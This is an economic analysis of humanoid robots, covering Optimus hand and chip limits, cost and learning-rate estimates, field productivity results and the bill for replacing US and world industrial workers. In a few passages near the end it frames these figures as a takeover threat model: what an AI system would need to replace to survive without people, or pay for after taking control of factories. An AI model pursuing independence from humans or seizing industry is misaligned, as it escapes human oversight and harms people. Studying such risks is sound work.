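Chip and battery makers are in a safer position because they have many other customers. When an analyst asked on the July call whether suppliers would invest alongside Tesla, the examples given were Samsung, TSMC and Panasonic, which had put billions of dollars into capacity for AI chips and batteries, according to the summary in *特斯拉 (TSLA) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿*. Tesla makes some other parts itself because it has found no suitable partner. A buyer who wanted joint makers to expand just as fast would probably have to pay for the plants or guarantee the orders.

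The supply of chips could still limit robot production. Musk said that without Terafab, the chip factory Tesla is building with SpaceX, there would not be enough AI chips to scale up Optimus. A chip plant that cost 20 billion dollars, processed 300,000 silicon wafers a year and got 100 good chips from each would make 30 million chips a year. That is about 670 dollars of capital per chip of annual capacity, excluding memory. The cost per robot is modest, but a robot maker can't buy just a small share of an advanced chip plant, and without its own plant it has to compete with data centres for chips.

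### The hand

The hand was the hardest part of Optimus to produce in 2026. Yi reports that by October Tesla had settled most of the robot's electromechanical design, but not the hand. A Tesla engineer also said that custom gears were not yet reliable enough, Lambert reports.

The problem had already delayed production. The Information found that some nearly complete robots sat unused at a Tesla site because they had no hands or lower forearms. It explains that a human hand and wrist can make about 27 movements, while a robotic arm that can make seven counts as agile. Each extra movement usually needs another motor, which has to be small but strong enough for useful work. Many companies fit simple pinchers instead.

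Tesla moved the actuators for its robot's hands into the forearm, where there is more room. This allows the fingers to be slim, but the force has to travel through the wrist, and each link along the way must be aligned and can wear out. Counterpoint Research estimates that the hands account for nearly 20 per cent of the cost of the robot's parts.

Durability is another problem. Musk said that fingers have to be soft enough to handle delicate objects yet survive constant wear, and that robots cannot heal as human skin does. *Tesla Reportedly Can't Get the Hands to Work on Its Optimus Robot* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that Tesla's answer is a "sensing glove" that an operator can swap quickly, in place of touch sensors built into the hand. A worn glove should be much cheaper to replace than a worn hand, but the glove doesn't reduce wear on the gears and motors underneath.

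How long a hand lasts also affects how many hand factories a robot workforce needs:

hands per year = 2 × new robots per year + 2 × robots in use ÷ life of a hand in years

If a million robots are in use and their hands last a year, they will need 2 million replacement hands annually, as many as a million new robots would need. If the hands last three months, they will need 8 million. The plants that make the drives require 1,500 to 2,500 dollars of capital for each pair of hands supplied per year, so plants for 8 million hands would cost 6 to 10 billion dollars and would only maintain the existing robots.

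## What one robot costs and how much human labour it replaces

A humanoid suited to factory work costs very roughly $50,000 to make in 2026. In a few simple jobs, the best-documented robots do about as much work as one person. If a robot could match a person across a whole workplace, replacing one worker would cost about $25,000 a year. Other reasonable assumptions about price, service life and output give annual costs from under $3,000 to more than $130,000.

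### Parts cost, production cost and price

The parts cost is what a maker pays for a robot's motors, gearboxes, chips and other components. Production cost adds assembly, testing, scrap and a share of the factory's cost. The selling price also has to cover research, sales, warranty repairs and profit, although a company trying to win customers may sell at a loss.

Bank of America's analysts put the cost of a humanoid robot's parts at about $35,000 at the end of 2025. The robot they had in mind, described in Bank of America Institute's *Humanoid robots 101* (2025), has 30 actuators, a depth camera, a laser scanner and mostly Chinese parts. Its hands can make six independent movements, which the bank thinks is enough for 60 to 70 per cent of what human hands do. Hands with 22 movements, like those Tesla is developing, would raise the cost.

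Roland Berger's *Humanoid robots 2026* (2026) forecasts that in 2035 a full-size industrial humanoid will contain $11,000 of parts and sell for $20,000 to $30,000, or 1.8 to 2.7 times the cost of its parts. At the same ratios, a robot with $35,000 of parts would sell for $64,000 to $95,000.

The table shows how far apart today's figures are. Amounts in yuan are converted at 6.8 to the dollar.

| Robot | Amount | What the amount is |
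|---|---|---|
| Noetix Bumi | $1,500 | price |
| Unitree R1 | $4,000 | starting price |
| Booster K1 | $4,400 | starting price |
| Astribot T1 | $13,200 | starting price |
| Unitree G1 | $13,500 | price |
| Average Chinese humanoid, early 2026 | $14,700 | cost per robot |
| Average Unitree humanoid, 2025 | $24,600 | price |
| Leju Kuavo series, 2025 | $45,300 | average price |
| Tesla Optimus V3 | over $60,000 | production cost |
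| Agility Digit, next version | $200,000 | price before deployment and upkeep |

Most of the Chinese prices come from Chen (2026), in *Humanoide Roboter erobern den Massenmarkt*, and the G1's from Lichtenberg (2026), in *More people will own a humanoid robot than a car by 2060*. The cheapest machines can't replace factory workers. The Bumi, for example, is 94 centimetres tall and weighs 12 kilograms, according to Fu (2026), in *人形机器人万元机时代来了*, which also gives the Chinese average. TechNode's *ENGINEAI says general-purpose humanoid robot costs have fallen below RMB100,000* (2026) reports a claim by the Shenzhen company EngineAI that a humanoid that can do practical tasks now costs less than 100,000 yuan (about $14,700). However, "practical tasks" could mean very little.

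At the other end of the price range, Agility charges $20,000 to deploy each Digit and about $36,000 a year for software and maintenance, which brings the total to $400,000 over five years. The Robot Report took these figures from the company's stock market filing. Customers can also rent a Digit for $8,500 a month ($102,000 a year), about 17 times what the Norwegian company 1X charges for its household robot. At least one customer seems willing to pay about that much. GeekWire reports that Agility's $300 million of orders come from a three-year contract for 1,000 robots, or $100,000 per robot per year. The order depends on Agility meeting certain milestones.

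### The cost of avoiding Chinese parts

Roland Berger estimates that trade rules and export controls make critical components two to three times as expensive for companies that cannot buy them from China. American rules could exclude Chinese suppliers of 13 such components.

Bank of America Institute's *Physical AI, part 2* (2026) forecasts that actuators and hands will make up 70 per cent of the parts cost in 2030. If they have the same share now, and if they are the parts that double or triple in price, a $35,000 set of parts would cost $60,000 to $84,000 without Chinese parts. That would explain much of the gap between the bank's Chinese estimate and its $90,000 to $100,000 estimate for pilot-stage robots, which Lichtenberg describes as Western-built.

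Morgan Stanley expects a gap of similar size to last for decades. Its report *Humanoids* forecasts that the price in rich countries will fall from about $200,000 in 2024 to $50,000 in 2050, while countries that rely more on Chinese suppliers could pay as little as $15,000. A buyer large enough to build its own parts plants might avoid the higher prices, but would then have to pay for the plants.

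### The learning rate

The learning rate is the percentage by which unit cost falls each time cumulative output doubles:

later cost = starting cost × (1 − learning rate)^d

Here *d* is the number of doublings. At a learning rate of 20 per cent, a $100,000 robot costs $80,000 after one doubling and $64,000 after two. Todd applies that rate to a starting cost of $100,000 and gets about $10,000 after ten doublings. Reaching exactly $10,000 takes 10.3 doublings, or nearly 1,300 times the starting output. The table repeats the calculation for two other rates, assuming 10,000 robots have already been built.

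| Learning rate | Doublings to reach $10,000 | Growth in cumulative output | Robots built by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 21.9 | 3.8 million times | 38 billion |
| 20% | 10.3 | 1,280 times | 13 million |
| 30% | 6.5 | 88 times | 880,000 |

At a learning rate of 30 per cent, Tesla's planned line at Fremont could bring the price down to $10,000 in less than a year at full output, but at 10 per cent the price would not fall that far until there were several robots for every person on Earth.

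Todd took the 20 per cent learning rate from solar energy and found estimates of 5 to 40 per cent for other industries. Forethought lists how many doublings it takes to halve costs in different sectors, and its figures are equivalent to learning rates of 13 to 29 per cent for a group of mostly electrical industries and 21 per cent for the economy as a whole, so Todd's choice is reasonable. For robots, the list includes an estimate of 50 per cent by the investment firm ARK Invest, but ARK does not publish its raw data and Forethought does not trust the estimate.

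The banks' forecasts imply that costs will fall much more slowly as output grows. Bank of America expects the cost of a humanoid's parts to fall from $35,000 in 2025 to just under $17,000 in 2030, while its shipment forecasts add up to a 126-fold rise in cumulative output. That is a fall in cost of about 10 per cent each time cumulative output doubles. Morgan Stanley expects a billion humanoids by mid-century, according to Interesting Engineering's *The Humanoid Robot Reality Check* (2026). If makers had built 10,000 by 2024, the fall in cost that Morgan Stanley forecasts, from $200,000 to $50,000, works out at about 8 per cent per doubling.

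The starting cost matters too. Todd's $100,000 is about right for a Western pilot robot but far too high for the average Chinese one. Tesla's cost is in between. If Optimus still costs $60,000 to make after the first 10,000 robots, a 20 per cent learning rate would bring the cost down to $10,000 after about 2.6 million robots. Fremont would take two and a half years to build that many at its target rate.

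Todd also thinks a humanoid could eventually cost $1,000 to $2,000, because it contains about a tenth as much material as a car. If costs fall 20 per cent with each doubling of cumulative production, going from $10,000 to $2,000 would take another seven doublings, or nearly 2 billion robots built in total, so a buyer who needs a robot workforce soon can't count on that price.

### Why early price falls may not continue

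Unitree's average price per humanoid fell 72 per cent, from 593,000 yuan in 2023 to 167,000 in the first three quarters of 2025. Fu reports that its production cost fell only 15 per cent, from 73,200 yuan to 62,200, so most of the price cut came out of Unitree's margin. CnTechPost's *Humanoid robots to consolidate China's export dominance, Morgan Stanley says* (2026) reports that the margin is still about 60 per cent.

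Unitree shipped more than 5,500 humanoids in 2025, so its cumulative output must have grown many times over since 2023. Even if it grew only 16-fold, a 15 per cent fall in cost would mean a learning rate of 4 per cent. Unitree changed its models during those years, so this is not a like-for-like comparison, but it gives little support to a learning rate of 20 per cent.

The industry average looks better. Fu cites the research firm GGII, which found that the cost per robot fell by 33 per cent between 2025 and the first quarter of 2026. Cumulative Chinese output probably doubled once or twice in that time, which would put the learning rate between 18 and 33 per cent. Some of the fall in cost may be due to makers selling smaller robots.

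Competition has also pushed prices down, but the lower prices may not last. Li (2026) reports in *China's humanoid robot race, Part 2* that much of the industry was still losing money in September 2026. Liao (2026) reports in *China's price war cuts humanoid robot hand costs in half* that the prices of high-precision parts have been harder to cut. Companies that lose money on each robot will eventually have to raise prices, find savings or close.

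Cost reductions are also limited because some parts, such as cameras and battery cells, are already made in such large numbers that doubling the number of robots hardly changes their cumulative output. If half the cost of a $100,000 robot is in parts that no longer get cheaper, and the other half falls by 20 per cent with each doubling, the robot costs $55,000 after ten doublings. It would cost $11,000 if the cost of every part fell at that rate.

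Average prices could rise as buyers move from small research robots to full-size ones with better hands. Morgan Stanley forecasts that the Chinese market will reach $15 billion and 446,000 robots in 2030 (published by the Shanghai Stock Exchange, 2026). That is about $34,000 per robot, well above Unitree's current average price.

### How many workers one robot replaces

The replacement ratio has three factors:

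replacement ratio = relative hours × relative speed × share of tasks the robot can do

Relative hours are the robot's working hours divided by a worker's, and relative speed is its output per hour divided by a worker's. A robot that works at half human speed for 16 hours a day replaces one person on an eight-hour shift, if it can do the whole job.

| Case | Relative hours | Relative speed | Share of tasks | Replacement ratio |
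|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half speed, 16 hours a day | 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Agility's sales model | 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Forethought's hypothetical robot | 3 | 2 | 1 | 6 |

Forethought's thought experiment assumes robots that can already do every physical task. They work day and night, and AI directs them to be as productive as the best human workers, which Forethought takes to mean twice the average output. In Bank of America's long-run forecast, each robot replaces fewer workers, 2.5 in industry and 1.5 in services.

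The share of tasks is the hardest factor to use correctly. Suppose a robot can do 60 per cent of a job at human speed for two shifts, or 16 hours, a day. The formula says it replaces 1.2 workers, but a person or another machine still has to do the other 40 per cent on both shifts.

### What robots have done in real plants

Humans are still faster than robots in car plants, according to Carscoops' *Walking, Talking Factory Robots Are Here, But Humans Are Still Faster* (2026). Results in other workplaces vary a lot by task.

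| Robot and task | Speed compared with a person |
|---|---|
| G2, tapping holes in seat-belt parts | up to 1.4 times |
| Robotera, sorting parcels, after six months on site | nearly 1.2 times |
| Aitu, loading fabric | 0.2 to 0.3 times |
| Robotera, sorting parcels, at first | 0.1 times |

The G2 robot took as little as 12.9 seconds for a job that took a worker about 18, according to People's Daily Online's *China's humanoid robots face their real test on the factory floor* (2026). Its maker says it completed 2,283 tasks in eight hours without an error in a trial at an electronics manufacturer. These results come from single stations where the robot repeats one movement all day.

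The parcel robots are a more useful case because the record includes the months when they performed badly. Huxiu's *人形机器人公布价格与工时，但经济账尚未落定* (2026) describes how the Chinese company Robotera brought them to a postal centre in Shenzhen. They had sorted about 600 parcels an hour in the laboratory but only about 100 on site, where the light was poor and the parcels varied in shape. Engineers trained the models by day and watched the robots at night. The robots reached 900 parcels an hour in March 2026 and 1,200 by the end of May, compared with just over 1,000 for an average worker and 1,200 for the best.

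The robots worked mainly from seven in the evening until two in the morning. At nearly 1.2 times human speed, seven hours of work gives a replacement ratio of about 1, before subtracting the labour of the engineers who were with them.

Making clothes is much harder for robots. The head of Aitu, a Chinese maker of sewing equipment, said its robots were only 20 to 30 per cent as efficient as people and could do only simple loading (Yangcheng Evening News, *人形机器人进厂，效率只有人工3成？*, 2026). At a trade fair in May, the robot took ten seconds to bring one piece of fabric to the table. It also needs different hands for different steps.

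Aitu nevertheless estimates that the robot could pay for itself in 18 months. Working two shifts at a quarter of human speed, it would replace half a worker, saving about $7,500 a year if a Chinese worker costs $15,000 a year. To pay for itself in 18 months, it would have to cost no more than about $11,000, which is less than the cheapest industrial humanoid in the price table, or work faster than it did in May.

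At BMW's plant in South Carolina, Figure's robots ran for more than 1,250 hours, ten hours a day on weekdays. They moved over 90,000 sheet-metal parts and helped build more than 30,000 cars. The target was 84 seconds per cycle. If each car took one cycle, 30,000 cars would need only 700 hours at that pace, so the robots were either slower than the target or idle for more than 40 per cent of the time. A robot beside a car line often has to wait for the line, which may explain any idle time.

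Huxiu found no project that had published its robots' price, working hours, human interventions and actual savings together. Without all four figures, a buyer can check only one or two factors of the replacement ratio.

Agibot has proposed measuring robots' work in "Worken", the number of active robots multiplied by the hours they work autonomously and by their output compared with a person's. Koetsier (2026), in *World’s Biggest Humanoid Robot Maker Wants To Change How We Measure Robot*, likens it to counting full-time workers. The largest result so far is 33,480 Worken for 300 robots at a theme park, according to Yicai's *给机器人算“绩效”* (2026), or about 112 hours of human-equivalent work per robot. The robots arrived in late September and Agibot announced the result on 29 October. If the count covers those five weeks, each robot did a little over half as much as a person working 40 hours a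 week. However, the figure comes from Agibot itself and covers performing and guiding visitors, not factory work.

### Supervision

At first, Agibot needed one member of staff for every robot it deployed. It now needs one for every three, and wants to reach one for every ten by the end of 2026. An employer has to subtract this labour from what the robot saves:

net workers replaced = replacement ratio − relative hours × supervisors per robot

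A robot that works one shift at human speed, with one supervisor for every three robots, saves two-thirds of a worker. At a quarter of human speed with the same supervision, it uses more labour than it saves. With one supervisor for every ten robots, the slow robot saves 0.15 of a worker. Better AI could therefore raise the value of existing hardware considerably by reducing how often a person has to step in.

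### Uptime, repairs and service life

Current humanoids run for two to eight hours on a charge, according to Roland Berger. If charging takes an hour, a robot with a two-hour battery can work 16 hours a day and one with an eight-hour battery about 21. Swapping batteries avoids most of the wait, while fast charging shortens battery life. Bank of America considers today's humanoids too fragile and maintenance-heavy for industrial sites that run around the clock.

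Agility's sales model assumes that a Digit robot works 120 hours a week for five years, or about 31,000 hours. By June 2026, the company's whole fleet had worked 65,000 hours at nine customer sites, just over twice what the model assumes for one robot. Nobody will know for years whether a single robot can last 31,000 hours.

Todd's robot lasts three years in continuous use, or about 26,000 hours, and needs maintenance worth a third of its price each year. Roland Berger finds that advanced hands last less than a year in volume use, which makes these figures more plausible. Replacing the hands once a year costs about a fifth as much as all the robot's parts, before any other maintenance.

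Robots may also become obsolete before they wear out. Fu reports that research models that had sold for 300,000 to 800,000 yuan one or two years earlier were selling second-hand for 30,000 to 60,000 yuan in May 2026. An owner who only wants the work done can ignore the resale price, but would still have to consider replacing the robot if a new model did twice as much work.

If use wears robots out faster than age does, running them for more hours a day saves less money than it seems to. A robot that lasts 30,000 hours and works at human speed does 15 years of work for a person on 2,000 hours a year, whether it takes five years or fifteen. Running robots day and night reduces the number the buyer needs at any one time, but each year of human work still uses up the same share of a robot's working life.

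### The cost per worker replaced

These pieces combine into one formula:

yearly cost per worker replaced = (price ÷ service life + yearly upkeep) ÷ replacement ratio

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price of one robot | $20,000 | $50,000 | $100,000 |
| Service life | 5 years | 4 years | 3 years |
| Yearly upkeep, as a share of price | 20% | 25% | 33% |
| Replacement ratio | 3 | 1 | 0.5 |
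| Purchase price per worker replaced | $6,700 | $50,000 | $200,000 |
| Yearly cost per worker replaced | $2,700 | $25,000 | $133,000 |

The low case combines Roland Berger's cheapest price for a full-size robot in 2035 with the hours and speed in Agility's model. The middle price lies between Bank of America's parts cost and Counterpoint Research's production cost for Optimus. A ratio of 1 extends roughly what the parcel robots achieved to jobs that no humanoid can yet do. The high case is a Western pilot robot that works two shifts at a quarter of human speed, like Aitu's, and wears out as quickly as Todd's. The table leaves out Forethought's ratio of 6 because no robot has come near it in a real workplace. At the low price, that ratio would reduce the yearly cost to $1,300.

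The replacement ratio differs by a factor of six between the low and high cases, slightly more than the price does. A cheap, slow robot can therefore cost more per worker replaced than an expensive, faster one. Agility's Digit costs about $80,000 a year over five years, including deployment and upkeep. If it really did the work of three people, that would be $27,000 per worker, close to the middle case. If it replaced only one, it would cost more than most warehouse workers. Dynamo, an investment firm, calculates that a rented Digit matches the cost of warehouse labour at about 330 hours a month, or roughly two shifts.

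The middle robot costs $25,000 a year, so it would be a good investment where a worker costs $50,000 a year and a bad one where a worker costs $15,000. That comparison doesn't matter to a buyer who cannot hire people at any wage. For that buyer, the purchase price per worker replaced matters more.

The table leaves out electricity and outside computing. Todd puts Optimus at 0.3 kilowatts, so electricity for 6,000 hours of work would cost about $180 at 10 cents a kilowatt-hour. Computing could cost far more. Todd thought running the AI might initially cost as much as $10 an hour, or $60,000 for the same 6,000 hours, but expected that cost to fall by two-thirds each year, which would bring it to about $6,700 after two years. If a robot runs its AI on its own chips, its purchase price already includes most of the computing cost.

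## The cost of replacing labour across an industrial supply chain

At mid-range estimates of price and performance, enough humanoids to staff all of US manufacturing would cost about $630 billion. Building the factories for them to work in as well would bring the total to about ten times that. The average US factory job uses roughly $450,000 of buildings, machines and other long-lived assets, while the robot that takes the job costs about $50,000.

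### Counting the workers

Direct workers are the employees of the factory that makes the finished product. Supplier workers are the people who make what that factory buys, and what its suppliers buy in turn, back to the mine. No company keeps a list of them, so statisticians work out their number from input-output tables, which record how much each industry buys from every other. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Input-output matrix* (2023) has these tables for the US economy for every year from 1997 to 2022.

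Suppose each dollar of robots uses 60 cents of parts, and each dollar of parts uses 30 cents of other parts. An order for $1 million of robots then requires $600,000 of parts. Making those takes another $180,000 of parts, then $54,000, and so on in shrinking rounds that add up to:

parts output = $600,000 ÷ (1 − 0.3) = $857,000

If the robot maker employs two people per million dollars of sales and the parts makers employ five, the order supports 2 direct jobs and 4.3 supplier jobs. Statisticians do the same sum for all industries at once with a matrix:

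jobs = *e* × (*I* − *A*)⁻¹ × *f*

Here *f* is what final buyers purchase from each industry, *A* is the table of inputs per dollar of output, *I* is the identity matrix and *e* is the number of jobs per dollar of output in each industry. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Handbook of Methods* describes this use of input-output data to estimate the employment needed to meet a given final demand. The *Employment Requirements Matrix*, which covers 1997 to 2014, gives the results as jobs per million dollars of each industry's production.

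Published multipliers can overstate how many supply-chain jobs automation would need to replace. The Economic Policy Institute's *Updated employment multipliers for the U.S. economy* gives 744 indirect jobs for every 100 direct jobs in durable manufacturing, which covers cars, machines and other long-lasting goods, compared with 122 in retail. But the institute's *Employment multipliers per $1 million in final demand, all private-sector industries* shows that "indirect" combines supplier jobs with induced jobs, which exist because workers spend their wages. A buyer replacing workers with robots has no reason to replace induced jobs, such as those at a café that serves factory workers. In metal ore mining, supplier jobs are about two-thirds of the indirect total. If the share is similar in durable manufacturing, there are about five supplier jobs for each direct job.

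In another respect, the multipliers can be too low, because standard input-output tables treat a new machine as a final purchase. The workers who build a gear grinder therefore don't count as suppliers of the plant that uses it, but a buyer who wanted the supply chain to last would have to replace them too.

### Three workforces

No existing supply chain makes 10 million humanoid robots a year, but the number of workers it would need can be estimated from value added, which is a firm's sales minus what it pays other firms for goods and services. Along a whole supply chain, value added sums to the price of the final product. US manufacturing produces about $2.6 trillion of value added a year, or roughly $205,000 per worker. At $35,000 each, 10 million robots would sell for $350 billion, which implies 1.7 million workers at the US average. A price of $20,000 would imply 1 million workers, and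 $50,000 would imply 2.4 million.

Starting from the assembly plants gives a much wider range. Denain and Rivière allow for 80,000 to 120,000 assembly workers, based on car plants. With five supplier jobs for each assembly job, the chain would employ about 600,000 people. RoboFab's staffing plan implies nearly 800,000 assembly workers, which would bring the total close to 5 million. The calculations below use the estimate of 1.7 million, which lies between these totals. It assumes American productivity, and a Chinese supply chain would probably employ more people for the same output.

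Official US manufacturing employment was 12.65 million in September 2026, according to *All Employees, Manufacturing* from FRED, the data service of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis.

The International Labour Organization, a United Nations agency, expects 186 million people, or 4.9 per cent of the labour force, to be unemployed in 2026, according to eTrade for all. That implies about 3.6 billion people in work. If industry has about 24 per cent of all jobs, it employs roughly 870 million people worldwide. Our World in Data's *Industry jobs as a share of total employment* (2025) uses the organisation's definition of industry, which covers mining, manufacturing, construction and the supply of electricity, gas and water. It warns that the organisation's estimates from 2020 onwards are subject to substantial uncertainty.

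| Workforce | Workers | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Chain making 10 million robots a year | about 1.7 million | estimate from value added per worker |
| US manufacturing | 12.65 million | official count |
| World industry | about 870 million | official employment total, assumed 24% share |

None of these workforces exactly matches the one an AI system would need to replace to survive without people. The robot chain leaves out most of the workers who make AI chips and run power stations, while world industry includes people who build houses and sew shirts. Cotra guesses that tens of millions of people keep today's AI population running, which is more than work in US manufacturing but fewer than work in world industry.

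### The estimate

The estimate has five premises: the number of workers to replace, the replacement ratio, the price of a robot, the years allowed for the job, and the new robot-making capacity this requires. The first three give the cost of the robots:

cost of robots = workers ÷ replacement ratio × price of one robot

For US manufacturing at the middle values, that is 12.65 million ÷ 1 × $50,000, or $633 billion. This table uses the same low, middle and high values for price, replacement ratio and service life as the calculation of cost per worker replaced.

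| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price of one robot | $20,000 | $50,000 | $100,000 |
| Replacement ratio | 3 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Service life | 5 years | 4 years | 3 years |
| Cost for the robot chain | $11 billion | $85 billion | $340 billion |
| Cost for US manufacturing | $84 billion | $633 billion | $2.5 trillion |
| Cost for world industry | $5.8 trillion | $44 trillion | $174 trillion |

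If 30 million people keep the AI population running, replacing them would cost $1.5 trillion at the middle values, with a range of $200 billion to $6 trillion.

The figures in the low column are not achievable in 2026, and even those in the middle column depend on better performance than any robot has achieved across a whole workplace.

The years allowed determine how many robots the factories must make each year, but only up to a point. A buyer who spreads the purchase over ten years finds that robots with a four-year life have worn out long before the last ones arrive. The required output is therefore:

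robots per year = robots needed ÷ years allowed or service life, whichever is shorter

With five years allowed, the results are as follows.

| Robots a year | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot chain | 110,000 | 425,000 | 1.1 million |
| US manufacturing | 840,000 | 3.2 million | 8.4 million |
| World industry | 58 million | 218 million | 580 million |

China expects to make about 100,000 humanoids of all sizes in 2026. Lichtenberg reports that Bank of America forecasts world shipments of 1.2 million in 2030. Staffing US manufacturing at the middle values would take more than two and a half times that many every year. The bank also expects there to be 3 billion humanoids by 2060, about 2 billion of them in homes. The remaining billion would be slightly more than world industry needs at one robot per worker.

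Assembly and parts plants together need about $12,000 of capital for each robot they can make per year, based on the central values of the earlier estimates. Capacity for 3.2 million robots a year would cost about $38 billion, and capacity for 218 million would cost $2.6 trillion. In both cases the robots cost much more than the factories that make them.

### Two adjustments to the number of robots

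The 12.65 million factory employees include managers, engineers, buyers and clerks. Software capable of running a factory could do their work without robots. Production and other non-supervisory workers make up roughly 70 per cent of the total. Replacing only them, with one robot per worker, would take about 8.9 million robots and cut the cost from $633 billion to $443 billion. The Bureau of Labor Statistics breaks down each industry's employment by occupation, so this division could be made job by job.

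The other adjustment makes a high replacement ratio harder to reach. A production line with 50 stations employs 150 people if it runs three shifts, and 50 robots working day and night at human speed could replace them all. If the line runs one shift, it employs 50 people but still needs 50 robots, because all the stations operate at the same time. Running those robots around the clock would triple the plant's output. To keep total output unchanged, the owner would have to close other plants and move their production to this one. A ratio of 3 therefore requires either plants that already run around the clock or an industry that concentrates its production in fewer plants.

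### Paying for the same factory twice

A robot's market price already includes a charge for the use of existing factories, as Forethought points out. Someone who adds up the price of the robots and the cost of new robot factories has counted part of the factories twice. The buyer can pay in either of two ways:

buying robots = number of robots × market price

building robot factories = cost of the factories + number of robots × running cost of making one

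How much the mistake matters depends on how far up the supply chain the buyer builds. The $12,000 figure covers only assembly and the main parts plants. US manufacturing, which has about $2.10 of capital for each dollar of yearly value added, gives a rough guide to the capital needed for the whole chain back to raw materials. At that ratio, making one $50,000 robot a year takes about $105,000 of capital.

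The table assumes an interest rate of 8 per cent. Ordinary manufacturers recover the cost of their plants over ten years, while a buyer in a hurry has to recover it in five.

| For one $50,000 robot | Assembly and parts plants | Every stage of the chain |
|---|---|---|
| Capital per yearly robot | $12,000 | $105,000 |
| Plant charge already in the price | $1,800 | $15,600 |
| Running cost and profit | $48,200 | $34,400 |
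| Plant charge over five years | $3,000 | $26,300 |
| Correct cost with new plants | $51,200 | $60,700 |
| Cost with plants counted twice | $53,000 | $76,300 |

Double counting adds less than 4 per cent for a buyer who builds only the assembly and parts plants, which is small compared with the other uncertainties, but about a quarter for a buyer who builds the whole chain. It would also matter more if robots became cheaper but factories did not. At a robot price of $10,000, a plant charge of $1,800 would be 18 per cent of the price.

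The first column suits an order the size of US manufacturing. At 80 kilograms each, 3.2 million robots weigh about 250,000 tonnes, far less than a thousandth of the world's annual steel output, so the buyer doesn't need new steelworks. A buyer cut off from all trade would be closer to the second column.

The $633 billion bill already includes the $38 billion for robot factories, because their builders recover that money through the price of the robots, provided that orders last long enough. On these figures, a manufacturer that expected orders to stop after five years would charge about $1,200 more per robot.

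### Staffing old plants or building new ones

The cost of robot factories is separate from the cost of the factories where the robots will work. A buyer who already controls an industry's plants avoids the cost of the plants. This matters in the debate on AI risk because AI systems that had taken control of the world's factories would have to pay only for robots.

CEIC's *United States NIPA 2023*, which reproduces Bureau of Economic Analysis data, puts the stock of US manufacturing fixed assets at $5.46 trillion in 2022 and $5.68 trillion in 2023. The bureau's *Private Fixed Investment* (2019) defines fixed assets as produced assets that firms use repeatedly or continuously for more than a year, and its investment figures cover structures, equipment and intellectual property. Forethought uses a similar figure for 2022 but mistakenly prints it as $5.4 billion instead of trillion. It makes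 the same error with value added, so the ratio between the two is unaffected.

Dividing the 2023 stock by 12.65 million workers gives about $449,000 per worker. Forethought's rounder figure of $5.4 trillion gives $427,000. The amount per worker varies widely between industries. In the table below, worker numbers are rounded except for manufacturing as a whole.

| US industry | Capital stock, 2023 | Workers | Capital per worker |
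|---|---|---|---|
| All manufacturing | $5,679 billion | 12.65 million | $449,000 |
| Vehicles and vehicle parts | $375 billion | about 1 million | $375,000 |
| Mining, oil and gas | $2,079 billion | about 0.6 million | $3.5 million |
| Construction | $489 billion | about 8.2 million | $60,000 |

In car making, the most similar of these industries to robot making, the plant per worker costs more than seven times as much as a $50,000 robot. In mining it costs about 70 times as much, so the price of robots would hardly affect the cost of a new mine. Construction is the exception, because builders use so little equipment that the robot would be nearly half of the combined cost of robot and equipment.

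For US manufacturing, robots and plants together come to about $6.3 trillion at the middle values, with a range of $5.8 trillion to $8.2 trillion. The range is narrow because plants make up most of the total and the calculation holds their value fixed.

That value is uncertain. Chemical makers, including drug companies, hold $1.58 trillion of the stock, and much of that is probably research, not machinery. Without the chemical industry and its roughly 900,000 workers, the average falls to about $350,000 per worker. A buyer who already had the designs could also leave out a good deal of intellectual property in other industries.

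On the other hand, the stock is valued after depreciation, so new plants would cost more. If the existing ones have lost a third of their value, as Tesla's have on average, $449,000 of used plant would cost about $670,000 new. This correction raises the estimate and the other lowers it, and about $400,000 per worker seems a reasonable round number.

The American figure does not apply worldwide. Multiplying it by 870 million workers gives about $390 trillion, several times the world's annual economic output, but most industrial workers have far less equipment than Americans do. Informal jobs, which include work in small workshops and on building sites, number 2.1 billion worldwide, according to the labour organisation's 2026 report.

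Scaling by output makes more sense. The United States produces very roughly a sixth of the world's manufactured goods by value, so American-style plants for the whole world might cost six times as much, or $34 trillion. They would need only about 76 million workers, while manufacturing now employs nearly 500 million people worldwide. At the middle values, robots for those 76 million jobs would cost $3.8 trillion, while robots for the existing 500 million would cost $25 trillion. Using American methods could therefore save over $20 trillion on robots, but would require spending more than that on plants wherever the existing ones are too simple.

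### Which premise matters most

The table starts from the middle estimate for US manufacturing, $633 billion, and changes one premise at a time.

| Premise | Lower bill | Higher bill | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workforce: robot chain or world industry | $85 billion | $44 trillion | about 510 |
| Plants: already available or new | $633 billion | $6.3 trillion | 10 |
| Replacement ratio: 3 or 0.5 | $211 billion | $1.3 trillion | 6 |
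| Price: $20,000 or $100,000 | $253 billion | $1.3 trillion | 5 |
| Service life: 5 or 3 years, over five years | $633 billion | $1.1 trillion | 1.7 |

The cost depends more on the number of workers to be replaced than on all other factors combined. Two estimates based on the same facts about robots could differ by a factor of hundreds if one covers only the robot industry and the other covers all the world's mines, factories and building sites. Going from 10 million to 90 million workers changes the cost more than going from the lowest to the highest robot price. This is why Cotra is right to ask for a count of the people behind the AI supply chain.

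Once the workforce is fixed, the next question is whether the buyer has plants. The replacement ratio and the price come after that and matter almost equally. They are linked, because robot makers can often raise the ratio by spending more on hands, batteries and sensors.

### Would the real bill be higher or lower?

An order for 12.65 million robots would push up prices. At the middle values, US manufacturing alone would need 3.2 million a year, and the world currently makes enough planetary and cycloidal reducers for less than a sixth of that number. Suppliers could charge as much as the most impatient customers would pay. But high prices also fund new capacity, and shortages of parts that factories already know how to make don't usually last many years. If the first 2 million robots cost twice the normal price, the total bill would rise by $100 billion, or 16 per cent.

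Falling production costs could more than cancel that out. If makers had already built 100,000 robots at $50,000 each, a learning rate of 20 per cent would bring the average cost of the next 12.65 million down to about $15,000, for a total of $190 billion. At 10 per cent, the average would be $28,000 and the total about $350 billion. At 4 per cent, the rate that Unitree's recent costs suggest, the saving would be much smaller. The $633 billion figure excludes learning, so it is probably too high for robots of a fixed design, though the added cost of better hands and longer-lasting joints could offset some of the saving.

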